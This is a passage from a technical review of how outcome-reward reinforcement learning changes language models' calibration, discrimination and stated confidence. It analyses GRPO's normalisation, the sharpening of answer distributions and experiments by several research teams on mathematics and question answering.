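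The values keep their order until they become indistinguishable. After raising the probabilities to the sixteenth power and renormalizing, 0.6 becomes 0.998, while 0.8 and 0.9 both round to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If every value rounded to 1, ECE would be 0.25 and AUROC 0.5. Agreement among samples reaches its ceiling much earlier. After the fourth power, 20 samples would be unanimous 92% of the time for a question that started at 0.8 and 99.7% of the time for one that started at 0.9. Most pairs of such questions would tie at 20 out of 20, even though their token probabilities still differed.

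Real training does not apply the same power to every question. For two-answer questions whose favoured answer is right with chance *a*, gradient ascent on expected correctness raises the log-odds of that answer at a rate proportional to

(2*a* − 1) × *q*(1 − *q*)

A question with a higher *a* starts at a higher *q* and moves faster from any given *q*, so the ranking of questions by *q* never changes if the model can adjust each one independently. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces *q*(1 − *q*) with its square root. At *q* = 0.99, the push is then 20% of what it was at *q* = 0.5, compared with 4% without the division. The division therefore makes *q* approach certainty faster near the end of training, but doesn't change the value it approaches.

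In practice, questions share parameters, and some kinds appear in training much more often than others. Suppose heavy training raises the answer probabilities on one kind of question to the eighth power, while light training raises those on another kind only to the second, with the results renormalized. A 0.6 of the first kind becomes 0.96 and a 0.8 of the second becomes 0.94, so the less reliable answer now has the higher confidence. Unequal sharpening can thus damage discrimination long before confidence saturates, and no single rescaling would repair it. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question is therefore especially informative.

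### Questions the model always fails

Outcome reward has no direct effect on the questions where overconfidence would be most serious. GRPO gets no training signal from a question the model always fails, because all the rewards in the group are equal. The same usually happens when success is rare. With a 1% chance of success per response, a group of 16 contains no right answer 85% of the time, and a group of 8, the size that Ma and colleagues used, contains none 92% of the time.

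Confidence on these questions can still change through spillover from training on other questions. Ma and colleagues suggest how this would produce overconfidence. A model's probabilities vary smoothly with its input, so extreme confidence on a training question should extend to similar questions. But changing one number in a problem can change the answer, so the model could be nearly certain and wrong on a question that resembles those it has mastered.

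The mechanism is plausible, but smoothness alone guarantees only that confidence extends some distance, possibly a tiny one. How far it extends depends on what the model has learned to treat as similar, which the reward does not determine. The same issue arises with abstention, because a wrong guess and an abstention earn the same reward on a question the model can never answer correctly. If the model starts guessing on such questions, it must have learned to guess from other questions.

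### Does the reward favour a single response?

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about the reward itself. They state that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal policy gives all its probability to a single correct response. They call this mode collapse. For a given question, expected reward is simply the total probability of all the correct responses:

expected reward = sum of *π*(*y*) over correct responses *y*

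where *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y*. If a problem has three correct derivations, a model that gives each a probability of one third earns 1, and so does a model that always gives the first. Every distribution over correct responses is optimal. The full proof in their appendix concedes this, and then considers only the extreme points of the set of optimal policies, which are the ones that put all the probability on one response. It shows that a collapsed policy can be optimal, but not that an optimal policy must collapse.

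Self-assessment usually concerns the final answer, and a weaker version of the claim holds for final answers. If a problem has only one correct answer, an optimal policy always gives that answer, whichever derivation it uses. Agreement and accuracy are then both 100%, so the model's certainty is justified. Unjustified certainty comes from the case of A and B above, where the model can't tell the questions apart and does best by always giving the likelier answer.

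A training algorithm may collapse a model onto one derivation even when the reward doesn't require it. Suppose that two correct derivations have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and that wrong responses make up the rest. If each response has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability, ordinary gradient ascent raises a correct response's score in proportion to its current probability. One step of size 1 raises the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, so the first derivation goes from 4 times as likely as the second to 4.65 times. Another common update rule, the natural gradient, would raise both probabilities in the same proportion and keep the ratio at 4. Any measure of confidence based on the probability of the whole response can therefore rise just because the model has settled on one way of writing out its reasoning.

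### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

The paper's other proposition concerns adding a calibration objective to outcome reward. Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, the direction that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let *φ* be the response's confidence. Accuracy (Acc) is the average of *R*, and overall confidence (Conf) is the average of *φ*. The proof assumes that Conf is greater than Acc and that right responses have higher confidence on average, so the covariance of *R* and *φ* is positive.

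The proof measures conflict by the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they point in opposing directions. This inner product has the opposite sign to Cov(*R*, *φ*), which is positive, so the gradients conflict. Intuitively, a model can lower its average confidence by giving more of its low-confidence responses, but those are more often wrong.

However, the calibration objective compares Conf with Acc, and training changes both. The appendix defines the objective in this way, but when it takes the gradient it keeps only the part that comes from Conf, as if accuracy were a constant. If the calibration error is the squared gap, (Conf − Acc)², restoring the missing part gives

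inner product = 2(Conf − Acc) × (Var(*R*) − Cov(*R*, *φ*))

The covariance equals Var(*R*) multiplied by the difference between average confidence on right responses and on wrong ones. Since *φ* lies between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1, so the covariance can't exceed Var(*R*). The two are equal only if every right response has a confidence of 1 and every wrong one has a confidence of 0, but then the model would not be overconfident. The inner product is therefore positive, and the two objectives agree.

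Suppose a model is right half the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Then Conf is 0.9, Acc is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.025. The inner product is −0.02 with accuracy held constant and +0.18 with the missing part restored. Making right responses more common raises accuracy ten times as fast as it raises average confidence, so the gap shrinks.

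The conflict remains when a training method first estimates accuracy and then treats that estimate as a fixed target for confidence. The original calculation then applies, and the method can lower confidence by favouring worse responses. The corrected result assumes that each response's confidence stays the same during the update. This is reasonable if confidence is a number written in the response, but not if it is the response's own probability, which the update changes. In that second case, the covariance counts twice, and the conflict returns if the average probability of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by more than 0.5. Both calculations also assume that the model can adjust the probability of each response independently.

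The proposition therefore does not show that accuracy and calibration must conflict, and any measured trade-off needs a more specific explanation. It also cannot explain why outcome reward alone would make a model overconfident. If the confidence attached to each response stayed the same, outcome reward would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap can widen only if training raises confidence in the responses themselves, as sharpening does.

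### An algorithm that distorts a sound reward

Even a reward designed to produce calibrated probabilities can fail if the algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict events that are partly random. For each yes-or-no question, the model gave a probability for "yes". Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

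They compared GRPO with two algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from a response's reward, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. They also ran GRPO without the division. One experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. In the other, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and the outcomes came from real experiments.

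| Algorithm | ECE, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, simulated | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

AUROC measures how well the predictions rank events that happened above events that didn't. In the simulation, GRPO pushed every category with a rate above 50% to the highest available prediction, 99%, and every category below 50% to the lowest, 1%. This erased the distinctions between categories on the same side of 50%, so AUROC fell as well. Accuracy, which counts predictions above 50% as "yes", was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

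A small example shows the cause. Suppose that an event happens 70% of the time, and that half of a group's responses predict 0.7 and half predict 0.9. All the responses in the group are scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores 1.10 lower. A log score discourages overconfidence by making the second difference much larger than the first. On average, 0.9 scores 0.15 lower than 0.7.

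GRPO divides each difference by the group's spread. With two equally common predictions, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference was, so the extra penalty for being confidently wrong disappears. The prediction of 0.9 gets +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The correct prediction of 0.7 averages −0.4.

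The same thing happens whenever the predictions in a group are close together, whatever their level. The average push on a higher prediction is proportional to 2 × 0.7 − 1, the factor that drives a model towards certainty under expected correctness. GRPO in effect turns a reward for accurate probabilities back into a reward for picking the more likely outcome. This calculation also holds for the Brier score, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they estimated the advantages under a Brier reward. They ruled out GRPO's clipping rule as the cause because changing it made almost no difference.

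The result does not explain overconfidence after ordinary outcome reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of sharpening but not the end point, so removing the division would not restore calibration. The division matters more when the reward adds a scoring rule for stated confidence. Even then, a group often contains both right and wrong responses, and the distortion should be weaker because they share one standard deviation. The distortion could return on questions where every response in the group is right or every one is wrong.

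### What belongs to the reward and what to the algorithm

The incentives to guess and to put all the probability on the most likely answer come from the reward, so any algorithm that maximises it well, including PPO and RLOO, should produce both behaviours. To remove these incentives, a developer has to change the reward or keep the model close to its starting point. Collapse onto one derivation and the distortion of a log score come from the update rule, which a developer could replace while keeping the reward. The model's behaviour on questions it always fails also depends on how it generalises, so neither the reward nor the update rule alone determines it.

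None of these predictions is directly about internal representations. Outcome reward depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities get the same reward on average, whatever their activations encode. To maximise reward, a model must identify the most likely answer to each question. It doesn't need to track whether that answer has a 60% or a 90% chance of being right, because it should give the same answer either way. The reward therefore gives no direct incentive to preserve this information, but it doesn't penalise preserving it either. The information may even remain useful during a long chain of reasoning, because a model that can distinguish doubtful steps from safe ones can check the doubtful ones.

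## Answer probabilities and agreement between samples, before and after training

Outcome reward acts directly on a model's answer distribution, so the theory is easiest to test there. The theory predicts that training will raise confidence but mostly preserve the ranking of questions by confidence, unless it sharpens the answer distribution much more for some kinds of question than for others. So far, confidence has risen sharply in one mathematics experiment, while calibration and discrimination have hardly changed in a set of question-answering experiments. These results differ partly because the researchers measured different probabilities.

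### Grouping answers by meaning

The simplest measure of confidence uses the token probabilities of a single response. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Because the product tends to shrink as responses get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence.

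Agreement between samples is harder to measure for open-ended answers because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, in three wordings used twice each, three read "Sydney", and one reads "Melbourne". Counting exact texts makes "Sydney" the most common answer, at 0.3. Grouping by meaning gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1.

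Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, measures how spread out these groups are. If *p* is a group's share of the samples,

semantic entropy = −(sum of *p* ln *p* over all groups)

In the example, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts the entropy to a confidence score by raising *e* to the power of its negative, which gives 0.41. Without the grouping, the score would be 0.21.

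A simpler score is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.6. The entropy-based score can never be higher than this share, so two studies using different scores could report different calibration errors for identical samples. Grouping also requires a judge, usually another language model. Yu and colleagues draw 16 answers per question, which makes 120 pairs to compare. If the judge wrongly separates equivalent answers, the model looks less certain than it is.

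### Why pretraining calibrates meanings

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early sign that post-training could damage calibration. In its plots for multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence was close to its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Post-training used RLHF, so the plots do not isolate the effect of outcome reward.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) gave models five worked examples and an open-ended question, sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were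 well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, so good calibration did not require high accuracy.

The result is surprising because pretraining scores only tokens and never meanings. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose resembles Kalai and colleagues' rescaling argument about log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but applies it to meanings. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favoured answer 70% of the probability, over all wordings, but is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other response by 4/3, which would lower its confidence to 60%. The average loss would change by

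−0.6 ln(6/7) − 0.4 ln(4/3) = −0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

They tested that condition by training a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 models. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's answers, right or wrong, from the question alone. Where the add-on could learn this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

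Outcome reward does not encourage this correction. The explanation also depends on the questions resembling the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on tests built from common misconceptions, much as people's confidence was misleading on Koriat's deceptive questions.

### What fine-tuning and reasoning change

SFT also minimises log loss, so on this account it should harm calibration less than DPO, whose objective is not a proper score. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. All three come from the same pretrained model, so this is good evidence that DPO caused most of the miscalibration in this case.

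It is much weaker evidence about outcome reward. The abstract states that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration, but DPO is not outcome reward. Many of the other instruction-tuned models were also overconfident, but they were trained with various mixtures of methods, and none isolates the effect of outcome reward. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after outcome reward, but doesn't rule it out. The comparison also covers only calibration, so DPO may have left the ranking of questions intact.

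Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. Suppose that 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the confidence, measured as that answer's share of the samples, is only 0.6. If this happens on most questions, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Nakkiran and colleagues expected poor calibration here because a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.

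Greater agreement between samples would improve calibration on such questions, and outcome reward is mostly applied to models that reason. Whether agreement increases too much seems to depend on how hard the questions are. When the instruction-tuned models reasoned, they were still underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but overconfident on a harder set of mainly competition-level problems.

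### A mathematics run in which confidence rose

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence during outcome-reward training itself. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been post-trained, with GRPO for about 120 updates. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also report that overconfidence error, their measure based on the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their text gives these two figures for AIME24, the 2024 edition of the AIME, but they match the averages over five tests in the main results:

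| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7 → 90.4 | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.078 → 0.104 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME24 | 27.5 → 42.5 | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME25 | 20.0 → 29.2 | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.483 → 0.556 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC23 | 63.2 → 76.1 | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC24 | 49.4 → 63.9 | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.315 → 0.370 | 0.759 → 0.693 |

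ECE fell on every test as accuracy rose. Overconfidence error rose on every test, but this is weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than it would normally be, because the figures do not fit the published formula. That formula adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so overconfidence error can't exceed ECE, yet after training it does on all five tests. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. If so, the measure could rise simply because the mildly overconfident bins became accurate enough to drop out of the average.

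The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret and suggests a small loss of discrimination. AUROC fell on four of the five tests, and the mean across all five went from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper prints 0.796 for the first mean, which doesn't match its rows.) AUROC rose on three sets of programming problems, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them, though those results don't separate token-based confidence from stated confidence.

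AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and an accuracy of 42.5% has a standard error of about 9 points. Sampling each problem several times reduces the noise within problems but not the error from having so few problems. The results on the other tests, including the 500 problems of MATH-500, move in the same direction, which is more persuasive than the AIME24 result alone.

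Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but a 500-token solution would need a typical token probability of 0.9997 to reach the starting model's value of 0.88, so they may have used a per-token average instead. If the 0.88 refers to AIME24, it also conflicts with the table. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which would be at least 0.60 for the starting model, but the table gives an ECE of 0.461.

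Under either calculation, the measure covers the wording of the whole solution as well as the final answer, so it can rise just because the model has converged on one derivation. The run therefore shows that the model's text became more predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the model's answers came to agree more than their accuracy justified.

### Question answering, where little changed

Yu and colleagues measured agreement between answers directly. As a baseline for their own training method, they trained three instruction-tuned models with outcome reward on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The models gave short answers from memory. The researchers then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on three other question sets not used in training.

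Averaged over the four sets, AUROC went from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama, from 0.788 to 0.782 for Qwen and from 0.743 to 0.748 for Mistral. ECE was almost flat, going from 0.173 to 0.186, from 0.259 to 0.258 and from 0.201 to 0.206. These averages hide a difference between the questions that resembled the training data and those that did not:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
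| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.188 → 0.308 | 0.295 → 0.257 | 0.705 → 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | other three sets | 0.492 → 0.496 | 0.132 → 0.162 | 0.762 → 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.236 → 0.255 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.841 → 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | other three sets | 0.364 → 0.366 | 0.244 → 0.243 | 0.770 → 0.764 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 0.246 → 0.307 | 0.256 → 0.253 | 0.775 → 0.794 |
| Mistral 7B | other three sets | 0.491 → 0.488 | 0.182 → 0.190 | 0.733 → 0.732 |

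Llama's results on the other three sets fit the prediction drawn from the human experiments. Its accuracy stayed the same while its calibration worsened, as would happen if its answers became more uniform but no more accurate. Llama's average ECE over all four sets also rose under four other ways of scoring the samples, so the result does not depend on semantic entropy. However, on the unfamiliar sets, Llama's ECE rose by only 3 percentage points, Mistral's rose by less than 1 point, and Qwen's did not rise. AUROC on these sets fell by less than 0.01 in every model, so the ranking of questions barely changed.

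Llama's large gain in AUROC on HotpotQA may partly reflect the researchers' decision to count refusals as wrong answers. Refusals fell from 12.6% of its responses before training to 5.3% after. If most of the 16 samples for a question were refusals and the judge grouped them together, the model would appear confident and wrong about a question it had sensibly declined. Fewer refusals would then improve AUROC even if the model's knowledge of its own limits had not changed.

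### Was the training too short to do damage?

Yu and colleagues' training was fairly light. Each of the 2,500 updates used eight responses to each of four questions, for a total of 80,000 responses, compared with roughly 246,000 in the mathematics run. Training adjusted a small set of added weights, and a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 discouraged the model from moving away from its starting point. Such a weak penalty would still allow near-certainty at the optimum, so the penalty alone can't explain the result.

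The change in accuracy is a better guide to how much effect the training had. Qwen gained only 2 points on HotpotQA, so its flat scores are weak evidence about the effects of heavier training. One likely reason for the small gain is that the task depends on recalling facts, and outcome reward cannot reinforce answers the model never produces. But Llama gained 12 points and Mistral 6, and both ranked HotpotQA questions better after training.

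The results of a further experiment are harder to attribute to light training. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the relevant passages, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked it to reason step by step. Training with outcome reward then raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on HotpotQA and on two datasets the model had not trained on. Across the three datasets, average ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.094 and, more importantly, average AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.780. The training changed the model substantially and made agreement a better guide to correctness, even on unfamiliar datasets. This is plausibly because a model that reads better finds the same right answer in the passages each time, while its wrong answers still vary.

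Model size does not seem to explain why the effect is mild. Without the passages, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 5 and 7 points on HotpotQA, and each model's average AUROC over the original four sets rose by only 0.004.

The models' training before outcome reward may matter more. Every model in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models are overconfident. The models may therefore have lost some calibration before outcome reward began. A stricter test would apply outcome reward to a model that had only been pretrained, because such a model is well calibrated and has more calibration to lose.

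### After reasoning, the last token copies a conclusion

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer token is a particularly poor measure of confidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues gave commonsense questions and content-moderation tasks to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training the models further, they sampled 64 responses per question and examined the single token that states the decision, such as "A" or "Unsafe". Depending on the model and task, 95% to nearly 100% of these tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was correct.

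To test where this certainty came from, they replaced the model's reasoning on each question with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another question. The model switched to the decision implied by the inserted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the preceding text points to a decision. Any uncertainty the model had about which line of reasoning to follow has largely disappeared from the probabilities by the time it writes the token.

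Training with GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this mostly to higher accuracy. Their figures support this explanation. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one moderation test, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.8% and ECE fell from 17.3 to 10.7 points, so average confidence went from 99.1% to 99.5%. Across the 12 combinations, the same sum gives 97–99% before training and 98–100% after it, so GRPO had almost no room to raise confidence on this measure.

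Yaldiz and colleagues argue that outcome reward can't repair the signal because the model rarely produces less confident responses that could be reinforced. Producing more of them would not be enough, though, because outcome reward would not favour them for being well calibrated. A token probability near 1 could also still carry information, since right answers might get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99.

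In the same study, SFT reduced ECE to between 4 and 12 points. The SFT models learned to give the decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so some of SFT's advantage may come from measuring the probability before any reasoning had settled the answer, rather than from the training method itself.

Comparing the conclusions of separate reasoning chains avoids this problem. If 12 of 20 chains end in "safe" and 8 in "unsafe", agreement is only 0.6, even though every decision token may have a probability above 0.99. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured this agreement in three reasoning models, two trained with outcome reward and one trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With eight samples per question, the average AUROC was 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in other scientific and technical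 subjects and 0.71 in the humanities. Agreement is therefore still informative in models trained this way, and most informative in mathematics, where developers use outcome reward most. Del and colleagues did not test earlier checkpoints, so the signal could have been stronger or weaker before training.

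## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

Most users see a model's response but not its token probabilities or repeated samples, so they can judge its confidence only from what it writes. Two research teams compared models before and after training with outcome reward and found that stated confidence rose to almost 100% and was no longer much higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Yet models that reason at length, many of them trained with outcome reward, usually state their confidence more accurately than ordinary assistants do. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons.

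### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a model to state its confidence is to ask how confident it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tried three methods: a percentage given with the answer, a probability between 0 and 1, and a rating given in a second turn, after the answer.

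The rating scale affects how informative a model's stated confidence is. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai in which more than 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. Ratings on a 0–20 scale were more informative.

Outcome reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so any change in that confidence is a side effect of training on the answers. In most training runs, the model writes only its reasoning and an answer, so it gets no practice at rating its confidence.

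### Qwen2.5 7B before and after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this side effect in Qwen2.5 7B, a model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy with outcome reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs that might not contain the evidence. They trained another on 15,000 math problems. Neither run had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

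| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics sets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

The AUROC column gives little support to the idea that training destroyed a useful signal, because the pretrained model's stated confidence was already close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

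The fall in ECE on HotpotQA does not reflect better self-assessment either. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 93% to 100%. If confidence had stayed at 93% while accuracy rose to 63%, ECE would have fallen further, to 0.30. The Brier score after training was also 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the model claimed complete certainty every time. On the six other sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the same rise in confidence made ECE worse.

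However, Damani and colleagues asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They instructed the pretrained model to analyse its confidence and report it with the answer. They did not give the trained model this instruction, but added an unfinished sentence about its confidence to the end of its response and let it fill in the number.

A further test suggests that this difference matters. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, almost the same as the pretrained model's 0.40. The two models' instructions still differed, since the trained model got detailed advice on looking for weak points. But much of the apparent damage on unfamiliar tasks may come from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The analysis helped less on HotpotQA itself,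 where average confidence was still about 96%.

### Models with more to lose

Finlay and colleagues ran a better test of erosion, because their models' stated confidence was informative to begin with. They first taught two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write a confidence rating in a fixed format, using SFT and a reward for the format alone. They then trained both models with outcome reward on mathematics problems. In the table, average confidence is again accuracy plus ECE. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

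| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | mathematics | 76.1% → 78.9% | 96.9% → 100.0% | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| 7B | GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 77.6% → 99.5% | 0.584 → 0.503 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 62.9% → 64.5% | 90.5% → 96.2% | 0.763 → 0.674 |
| 30B | mathematics | 75.1% → 83.3% | 88.8% → 99.5% | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| 30B | GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 78.8% → 99.9% | 0.626 → 0.503 |
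| 30B | TriviaQA | 52.6% → 57.4% | 82.4% → 99.2% | 0.597 → 0.509 |

On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence rose by 22 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 3. This is the pattern we would expect from the human experiments. Discrimination also fell, almost to chance in five of the six rows. On SimpleQA, where only about 5% of answers were right, AUROC fell for the larger model and rose slightly for the smaller one.

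Finlay and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that ranked best on ECE and AUROC in mathematics. This should favour the trained model, which makes the losses more convincing.

Rescaling can often repair sharpened token probabilities, but it can't repair a stated confidence of 100% for every answer, because identical values don't rank the answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence after GRPO was concentrated on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this clustering persists throughout reinforcement learning even when the reward penalises miscalibration, and it limits how many different values the model tries. The model cannot learn when 60% would be right if it never writes "60%" during training.

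### What the stated number leaves out

A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence with three other signals on answers from the models they had trained with outcome reward. The figures are AUROC.

| Signal | HotpotQA | Six other sets | Mathematics | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
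| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe of the last layer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On HotpotQA, answer probability was a fairly good guide to correctness even though the model's stated confidence was useless. Damani and colleagues describe answer probability as performing poorly, which is true of its calibration, since adding ECE to accuracy gives an average answer probability of about 99%. But small differences just below 100% still ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time. The model's output distribution therefore contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that studies consistently find token probabilities better than stated confidence at separating right answers from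 wrong ones.

The classifier is weaker evidence about what the model itself knows, because it is a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B that the researchers trained to read the first model's solutions and predict which were right. Its score of 0.78 in mathematics shows that the question and solution contain clues to correctness, such as a difficult topic or a skipped step. The model that wrote the solution may not have detected those clues.

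The probe reads the trained model's own activations, so its 0.65 in mathematics is evidence that the model has information it doesn't state. Its 0.55 on HotpotQA doesn't show that the information was missing, because a linear probe of one layer can miss information that is encoded in other layers or that a linear rule can't extract. Answer probability did better on the same questions, so the probe did miss something. Damani and colleagues reported neither answer probabilities nor probe results for the pretrained model, so these figures can't show whether training strengthened or weakened either signal.

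Fine-tuning is another way to test whether a model has usable information that its poor confidence ratings don't reflect. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and measured how often they agreed. They converted each level of agreement into the accuracy usually found at that level, then fine-tuned the model to state that number. On new problems from GSM8K, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while accuracy stayed about the same. Evidently, the model either could already predict its own consistency but didn't report it, or could easily learn to predict it.

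GPT-4.1-mini learned a fairly narrow skill. Training on single confidence ratings did not help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Because it is a finished commercial model, its poor initial ratings can't be attributed to outcome reward in particular.

### Reasoning models that state confidence better

Zeng and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about training for reasoning. They compared three kinds of model built on the same pretrained Qwen2.5. The instruct version is an ordinary assistant. The distilled version learned by SFT to imitate 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, 600,000 of them long chains of reasoning. The third model is the distilled version after further reinforcement learning, on programming for the 14-billion-parameter model and on mathematics for the 32-billion-parameter one. These are the results for the larger size,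 in the order instruct, distilled, and distilled with reinforcement learning:

| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7 / 65.7 / 51.3 | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 | 0.695 / 0.813 / 0.928 |
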